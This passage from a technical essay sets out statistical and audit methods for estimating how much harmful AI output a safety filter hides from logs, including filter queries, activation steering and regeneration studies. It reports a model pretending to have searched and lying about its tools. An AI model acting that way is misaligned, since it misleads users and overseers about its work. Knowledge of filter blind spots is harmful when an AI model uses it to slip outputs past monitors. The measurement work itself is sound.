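where R is the largest value divided by the (k+1)th largest. For example, suppose ξ is 0.5, and a filter removes every score above 10, which is 1% of outputs. In a log of 10,000 scores, the largest is about 9.95 and the 501st largest about 4.10. The formula then gives a D of 0.010, or one hidden output for every hundred in the log, without any count from the operator.

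This is attractive for a log, but I would use it cautiously. Many graders score on a scale with a fixed maximum, which can produce the same bend with no filter. Also, a filter that gradually becomes stricter doesn't produce a clean cut. Insurers see this gradual effect when they inspect the largest claims more closely, and they model it differently. *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2015) also covers the case where the line stays straight to the top, and warns against using its estimator there to extrapolate far beyond the observed values.

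### Planting a second filter

An evaluator can test the method by hiding some of the logged outputs and seeing whether the method recovers them, since the outputs the real filter removed aren't available to check an estimate against. In the 1,100-request example, the real filter removes outputs with scores above 2 and leaves 1,027. The evaluator adds a second filter that removes scores above 1, which hides another 170 outputs, 136 ordinary and 34 risky.

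1. Delete every logged output that scores above 1, along with its request.
2. Run the whole method on the remaining 857 outputs, including the step that learns the cut-off.
3. Use the fitted curves and weights to estimate how many outputs scored between 1 and 2.
4. Compare this estimate with the 170 that were deleted.

The second step matters because giving the method the planted cut-off would test only the regression. The comparison also has to stop at a score of 2. If the method works, it will estimate that about 243 outputs scored above 1, but the real filter removed 73 of those, so the evaluator has nothing to compare them with.

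I calculate that chance would typically put even a correct method's estimate about 28 outputs away from 170. Only 16 risky outputs score below 1, so the standard error of their estimated mean is 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the full log. The test can still catch a serious failure, such as the estimate of 87 that ordinary least squares would give.

It is worth repeating the test at several cut-offs.

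| Planted cut-off | Outputs hidden | Risky outputs left to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 63 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 170 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 329 | 7 |

With a lower cut-off, the method must extrapolate further, which is closer to the real task, but it has less data to work from. If the estimates are consistently too high or too low, and the error grows as the cut-off falls, the assumed curve is probably wrong.

Statisticians use a similar check when they fill in missing values. The standard practice, described in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (2026), is to delete a few observed values at random and compare them with the method's guesses. In the simulations in *Masking criteria for selecting an imputation model* (2025), methods that did well on deliberately hidden values also did well on the truly missing ones. But the truly missing values were missing completely at random or for reasons that the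 observed data could explain. A safety filter removes outputs because of what they contain, so hiding logged outputs at random would test an easier problem. *How Deep is your Guess?* (2024) points out that, for medical records, the choice of which values to hide can change the results considerably.

Hiding outputs using a cut-off on the evaluator's own score is an easy test, because the real filter probably uses a different score. A harder test is to run a separate safety classifier over the logged outputs, hide the ones it would block, and check how well the method recovers their number and average severity.

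### Why passing doesn't validate the hidden tail

If the method passes, the assumed curve works for scores between 1 and 2, but the test gives no information about scores above 2, which are the ones the evaluator wants to know about. In the earlier variation with 100 extreme requests whose outputs average 5, the log usually contains none of those outputs. The planted filter would then hide the same 170 outputs and the method would recover them equally well, but the true harm rate would be 14.4% instead of 6.6%.

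A better test on the same log couldn't fix this. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) gives an example in which each record has three independent fields, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. A third of the records are complete, a third lack the last field, and a third lack the last two. Among the records that lack only the last field, the missing value is 1 three-quarters of the time, but an analyst working from the complete records would guess half. The visible data have exactly the same distribution as if the fields had gone missing at random, so no test that uses only visible data can distinguish the two cases. This example is easier than a truncated log, because the analyst can see that every incomplete record exists.

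### Sensitivity runs

The evaluator can't confirm the assumptions from the log, so they should change one assumption at a time and see how far the estimate moves. To apply the method of Kouridakis and colleagues to a real log, the evaluator has to guess the number of intervals k, the minimum pass rate α and the noise distribution.

The number of intervals, k, is the easiest assumption to vary. For the filter that hides only scores from 2 to 3, assuming one interval gives a harm rate of about 4.5%. Assuming two intervals lets the method find the gap, and the estimate rises to 6.6%. Adding a third or fourth should then change little except the precision. It is reassuring if the estimate stabilizes, but if it keeps changing as k rises, the log doesn't support any particular value.

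For the original filter, which removes everything above 2, changing the other assumptions has these effects.

| Assumption | Estimated pre-filter harm rate |
|---|---|
| Normal scores, standard deviation 1 | 6.6% |
| Standard deviation of 0.9 for risky outputs | 5.3% |
| Standard deviation of 1.1 for risky outputs | 8.3% |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, same logged averages | 5.5% |
| Pass rate fixed at 95% | 5.0% |
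| Pass rate fixed at 90% | 10.0% |

The log doesn't provide strong evidence against any of the alternatives in the table. The two fixed pass rates imply mean risky scores of about 1.70 and 2.37, both within two standard errors of the original estimate. The logged risky scores would have a standard deviation of 0.62 if the true standard deviation were 1.1 and 0.60 if it were 1, and 50 outputs are too few to detect that difference.

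The evaluator can fit a t distribution and estimate its degrees of freedom from the data, instead of choosing the shape of the curve in advance. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) does this for a related problem and treats a large estimate of the degrees of freedom as evidence that the errors are normal. In a filtered log, though, that evidence comes almost entirely from the mild outputs.

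The heavy-tailed curve makes little difference here because the harm threshold is close to the logged scores. In the earlier tail comparison, where the threshold was 4, the same change of curve multiplied the harm rate by 57.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of curve matters, using predictions they could check. From up to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they predicted the highest chance of a harmful answer to any single query among up to 90,000 others. Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries underestimated that chance 34% of the time. Fitting a bell curve to all the queries, on a transformed scale, underestimated it 72% of the time. They had no filter and could see the riskiest queries in their sample, so estimating from a filtered log should be harder.

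### Signs that the method has failed

Very large weights are a clear warning. A useful summary of the weights is the effective sample size, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, it is about 989 for the 1,027 logged outputs. If one extreme output with a weight of 741 gets through the filter, the effective sample size falls to 6, and the estimate then depends almost entirely on that output.

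The fitted region ends at the highest logged score even if there was no filter, so an evaluator who reports that score as the filter's cut-off may be wrong. The spacing of scores near the edge helps to show whether there was a filter. Neighbouring scores there are about 0.01 apart with a real cut-off at 2, whereas the highest few scores would typically be a few tenths apart without a filter.

Kouridakis and colleagues' algorithm can produce two further warning signs. If the answer lies on the edge of the ball around the least-squares fit, it reflects the limit set by the ball more than the data. If the repeated fits don't mostly agree, the evaluator shouldn't just choose one of them.

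### What to report

A reader should be able to see which parts of the result come from the data and which come from assumptions. I suggest giving the information in this order:

1. The harm rate meant (pre-filter, delivered or logged), with the definition of harm and what counts as an output.
2. Every stage that could have removed outputs, including the evaluator's own exclusions, and whether its rule is known.
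3. The number of outputs in the log, the number labelled harmful, and any count of removed outputs. If there is no count, the report should say so.
4. The bounds that follow without a model of the missing outputs.
5. The model-based estimate, its sampling error, its assumptions and the result of the planted-filter test.
6. The range from the sensitivity runs, including the runs that gave inconvenient answers.

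The bounds come before the estimate because otherwise a reader may take the estimate's sampling error for the whole uncertainty. For the 1,100-request example, suppose the operator guarantees that at least 85% of outputs reach the log. A short statement could then read:

> We estimate the pre-filter harm rate, meaning the share of all generated outputs with a severity score above 2. A safety classifier removed some outputs and their requests before logging, and we don't know its rule. We excluded nothing ourselves. The log contains 1,027 outputs, none of them harmful. Nobody counted the removed outputs, but the operator guarantees that at least 85% of outputs reach the log. The harm rate is therefore between 0% and 15%. If scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and the classifier uses a single cut-off, our estimate is 6.6%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. In a test where we hid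 170 logged outputs, the method estimated how many were hidden to within the expected error. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 5% to 10%. We have no data on outputs that score above 2, so we can't check the part of the score distribution that determines our estimate.

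## Getting data on the blocked outputs

The methods so far produce estimates that depend on outputs nobody has looked at. Sometimes the filter's owner still has those outputs, or the evaluator can produce a substitute. These options differ in what they identify, the resources they need and the assumptions they still require.

| Source of data | What it identifies | Main cost | What the evaluator still assumes |
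|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of blocked outputs | The harmful share of blocked outputs | Somebody has to store and read harmful text | The count of blocked outputs is complete and the readers judge correctly |
| Queries to the filter | The pass rate for texts that the evaluator submits | An agreement with the owner, and often thousands of queries | The submitted texts resemble the model's own outputs |
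| A change in the cut-off | The outputs between the old and new cut-offs | Little, if the owner discloses the date | The model and its users behaved the same before and after |
| Two filters on the same outputs | The harmful outputs that both filters missed | A second filter, and people to read what either one catches | The filters miss harm independently |
| Regenerated responses | The pre-filter harm rate for the stored requests | Computing, and access to the model without its filter | The stored requests are complete and the new responses resemble the old ones |
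| Importance sampling | The chance of a rare harmful response to a given request | Access to the model's weights | The grader is accurate and the requests are representative |

### Reading a sample of blocked outputs

In the example with a million outputs, the filter blocked 20,000 and left 98 harmful ones in the log, so the pre-filter harm rate could be anything from 0.01% to 2.01%. Suppose the operator lets the evaluator draw 500 blocked outputs at random, and human reviewers find that 300 are harmful. This gives an estimate of 60% for r_hidden, or about 12,000 harmful outputs among the 20,000 blocked. Adding the 98 in the log gives an estimated pre-filter harm rate of 1.21%.

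The standard error of r_hidden is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The identity multiplies r_hidden by the blocked share of 2%, so the 95% interval for the harm rate is only ±0.09 points. The evaluator can compute this interval without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution or the filter's rule. Even 50 blocked outputs would narrow the interval to about ±0.27 points.

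Even if the readers found no harmful outputs in a sample of 500, up to 0.6% of the blocked outputs could still be harmful. That would be 120 harmful outputs, more than the log contains.

The sample has to be random. Companies that review blocked outputs tend to start with the ones their classifier scored highest, and a sample from that queue would make r_hidden too high. It also helps to mix in some logged outputs without telling the readers which are which, since people who know that a filter blocked something may be quicker to call it harmful. Running the automatic grader on the same sample then measures its error rates on blocked outputs, which can be very different from those on the log.

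An audit covers only the filtering stages whose removed outputs were saved. For example, a sample of the classifier's blocks contains no information about traffic that a retention rule dropped. If the classifier stops a response partway through, reviewers see only the beginning, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how to count responses that were harmless up to that point.

### Querying the filter

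An owner who won't release blocked outputs may still agree to run the filter on texts the evaluator supplies. Earlier sections used such membership queries to correct a regression on severity scores. With access to the real filter, the evaluator can submit whole texts and directly measure how often harmful ones pass.

If the million-output example has 12,098 harmful outputs, of which 98 passed, the filter passes 0.8% of harmful outputs. Suppose the evaluator collects 1,000 harmful responses from an earlier version of the model and the filter passes 8. Dividing the 98 in the log by 0.8% gives 12,250 harmful outputs, close to the true 12,098. But because only 8 responses passed, the 95% interval for the pass rate is wide, from about 0.35% to 1.6%. The estimated number of harmful outputs could therefore be as low as about 6,200, and the high end is above 20,098, the maximum possible given the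 number of blocked outputs. Measuring the pass rate to within about 20% would take roughly 12,000 queries, whereas reading 500 blocked outputs measured r_hidden to within about 7%.

More queries don't help if the submitted texts don't resemble the deployed model's harmful outputs. If the earlier model's harmful responses were subtler and the filter passed 2% of them, the estimate would fall to 4,900. If the filter passed none of them, the evaluator could not calculate an estimate.

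The agreement should specify the version of the filter, because a log from March may reflect a rule that the owner replaced in April. The evaluator should also give the filter the same prompt and conversation it had in deployment. The filter's score is more useful than a yes or no. The owner should exempt the evaluator's account from enforcement, since sending thousands of harmful texts could get an ordinary account blocked. Owners have a reason to limit queries, because the answers would also help an attacker find harmful texts that pass the filter.

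Testing the arrangement by running the filter again on a few hundred logged outputs takes little effort. All of these outputs passed the filter before, so if it now blocks some, the owner is running a different version, the filter has less context than it had before, or it acts partly at random.

### When the owner moves the cut-off

A looser filter lets through outputs that the old one would have blocked. In the example with 1,000 ordinary and 100 risky requests, suppose the owner raises the cut-off from 2 to 3. A new log from the same number of requests then includes about 56 outputs scoring between 2 and 3, or 5% of everything generated. About 17 more score above 3 and are still blocked.

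The regression fitted to the old log predicts how many outputs score between 2 and 3, and the evaluator can now check that prediction by counting them in the new log. A planted filter can't provide this test. If the regression predicted 56 and the new log has 20, the assumed curve is wrong in part of the region that determines the harm rate.

The comparison fails if something else changed at the same time, and companies may well update a filter when they release a new model. Suppose the number of risky requests doubles in the month of the change. The number of outputs scoring between 2 and 3 is then about 90 instead of 56. The evaluator might try to correct for this using outputs scoring between 1 and 2, which both logs contain. Those rise by a fifth, from 170 to 204, so scaling the 90 down to match gives 75. This is still too high, because risky requests produce a larger share of the outputs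 between 2 and 3, so that group grows faster. Comparing within each kind of request works here, because the rate of outputs between 2 and 3 is the same before and after the change, at about 21 per 1,000 ordinary requests and about 34 per 100 risky ones.

Nobody should loosen a filter just to take a measurement, because users would receive the extra harmful outputs. Tightening a filter provides the same information, since the log from before the change contains what the new rule removes. The filter's owner can also store outputs that fall between the current cut-off and a looser one, while still withholding them from users. Doing this for a random share of traffic removes the before-and-after problem, because the outputs logged under the two rules come from the same weeks.

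### Running two filters side by side

Some harmful outputs get past the filter and are so rare in the log that a random sample rarely includes any. A second filter can help to count them. Suppose both filters check every output, and people read whatever either one flags. Filter A catches 80 harmful outputs and filter B catches 60, with 48 in common. A therefore caught 80% of the harmful outputs that B caught. If A catches 80% of all harmful outputs, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general,

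total ≈ (A's catches × B's catches) / catches in common.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The two filters caught 92 different harmful outputs, so by this estimate 8 got past both. If those 8 were among a million outputs, somebody who read 10,000 at random would have about an 8% chance of finding any of them.

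Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about ±8. Assuming the filters work independently can cause a larger error. Suppose there are still 100 harmful outputs, but the filters look for similar things and both catch 56 of them. The formula then gives 80 × 60 / 56, or about 86. Together the filters caught 84 outputs and missed 16, but the evaluator would conclude that they missed about 2.

Real classifiers probably overlap like this, because blatant harm is easy for all of them to catch. Splitting the outputs by type removes some of the bias. Suppose half of 100 harmful outputs are blatant and half are subtle, that A catches 95% of the blatant ones and 65% of the subtle ones, and that B catches 90% and 30%. A again catches 80 in total and B catches 60. If the filters are independent within each type, the pooled formula still gives only about 91, while applying it to each type separately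 gives 50 and 50, which add up to the correct total. Filters that are correlated within a type would still make the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat the result as a rough minimum.

Both filters have to check the same outputs. Many systems run them in series, so the second checks only what the first passed. The two filters then never catch the same output, so the formula doesn't work.

### Generating the responses again

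If the log has the requests but not the blocked responses, the evaluator can send the requests to the model again. The new responses replace the missing ones only if the log includes the requests whose responses the filter blocked and somebody grades the new responses before the filter acts on them. In the 1,100-request example, with a cut-off at 2, the estimated harm rate depends on both conditions.

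| Requests available | Graded before filtering | Graded after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,100 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Only the 1,027 in the log | 4.6% | 0% |

The evaluator no longer has to assume a bell curve to get the correct 6.6%, because they can see outputs above the cut-off. An outside evaluator often can't meet the second condition, since a commercial API may filter the new responses too. However, they can run an open-weight model without any filter.

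Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest published test of regenerated responses, a method they call deployment simulation. They wanted to predict a new model's behaviour before release, not to recover blocked outputs. They chose user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next response. They then used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model with fixed instructions to measure the rate of each known kind. After release, they applied the same grader to real traffic and compared the rates.

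The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The researchers also excluded the data described earlier, such as Temporary Chats and API traffic. They used about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each of three earlier models.

Across 60 comparisons, covering 20 categories and three models, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. That is impressive, but the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 responses, so a prediction could be wrong by a factor of two or three without lowering the correlation much. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 92 instances of sexual content per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 110. For extremism, it predicted 1.3, and the actual rate was 4.6. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates, and the predictions were too low in 8 of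 the 11 categories of disallowed content.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the environments had matched perfectly, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

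The simulation also failed to beat the simple assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8. This suggests that if a model has changed little, last year's audit of blocked outputs may be about as informative as a new simulation.

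Williams and colleagues don't say whether their sample included requests whose original responses a filter had blocked, or whether they graded the new responses before or after filtering. Two of them, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), give a partial answer in a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They say they measured both the simulated and the real rates with OpenAI's full set of safeguards running, so the rates describe the deployed system and not the model alone. The published accuracy is therefore evidence about harm that gets through. To find out whether regeneration predicts blocked harm equally well, OpenAI would have to compare simulated responses, graded before filtering, with an audit of real blocked ones.

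The method also regenerates only one response at a time, within a conversation that the original system helped to shape. If a filter blocked an earlier response and the user gave up, simulations based on the log will not include the requests the user would have made next.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside evaluators rarely have a company's requests, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, the public collection of volunteers' conversations. They used each of three models to regenerate the last response in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The predictions from WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the higher rate of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

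An error factor of 2.44 is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty that a missing filter can cause, but it is an average over all the tracked categories. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

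Public data can already be filtered. The newer WildChat-4.8M release, for example, leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, presumably the ones most likely to draw out harmful responses. Grading outputs before filtering them wouldn't fix this, because the risky requests would already be gone.

### Harms too rare to find by regenerating

Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Importance sampling can estimate such small probabilities without enormous samples. The evaluator samples from a model altered to produce harm often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

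Angell and colleagues make the altered model by *activation steering*. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference while the model is writing, which pushes it toward harmful answers. For each sampled answer, they calculate the probability p that the original model would have written exactly that text and the probability q that the altered model would. With k answers, the estimate for one request is

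chance of harm ≈ (1/k) · Σ h·p/q,

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the original model has only a 5% chance of including a harmful one, while 500 from the altered model include about 250. If each of those 250 is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, and the estimated harm rate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

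The weights vary a lot from answer to answer. If the altered model rarely writes a kind of harmful answer that the original does write, a single such answer can dominate the estimate, as one extreme request did in the weighted logs. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the altered model with the original, or by switching back to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

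The method needs the model's weights, so using it on a commercial model requires the company's cooperation. It also relies on an automatic judge. The tests used small fixed sets of prompts: 313 harmful requests, and 20 leading questions for each of two other traits. They covered only single responses from models that don't reason before answering. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with the 10,000 ordinary samples used as a check.

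To get a harm rate, an evaluator also has to average the estimates over realistic requests. Importance sampling finds rare responses only for requests the evaluator already has, so if the filter removed the risky requests from the log, the average will be too low even if each estimate is precise.

### Privacy and the storage of harmful text

Companies are reluctant to share blocked outputs because the conversations around them are private and the text itself may be dangerous. Some of it, such as sexual material involving minors, may be illegal for an evaluator to hold.

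An operator can allow an audit by storing only a random sample of its blocked outputs. In the million-output example, it could keep each blocked output with a probability of 1 in 40, which leaves about 500, and store only a count of the rest. It has to sample as the blocks happen, because the text may have expired by the time someone requests it. Readers can work on the operator's own machines. Once they have agreed on the labels, the operator can delete the text and keep the label, the category and the severity score. Nobody can check the readers' judgement against the text after that, so a second team should label part of the sample before the text is deleted.

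The evaluator may not need to read any text. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic collected the data with a privacy-preserving tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. A company could measure r_hidden in the same way by running an agreed grader on the blocked outputs and releasing the total. The evaluator would then have to trust the company's procedure and the grader, which is most likely to misjudge harmless outputs that a filter blocks. Having people read even a few hundred of the blocked outputs would provide a correction.

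### The access that evaluators have now

In the autumn of 2026, two large AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company has given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in a few set categories, including customer data.

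OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and some internal evaluations, and says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project for six people. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

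These projects may not produce a pre-filter harm rate for customer traffic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Some assessors will see monitoring records, which could support a similar audit of OpenAI's internal monitors, but an evaluator interested in ordinary users would have to ask for blocked customer outputs separately.

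Access to data also doesn't guarantee that anyone else can check the result. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

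A harm rate should be easier to publish than that evidence was, because it requires no text and only four numbers: the share of outputs blocked, the harm rate in the log, the size of the blocked sample and the number of harmful outputs in that sample. The company can even keep its total traffic secret. An evaluator negotiating access should get the company to agree to release those numbers before anybody knows what they are.
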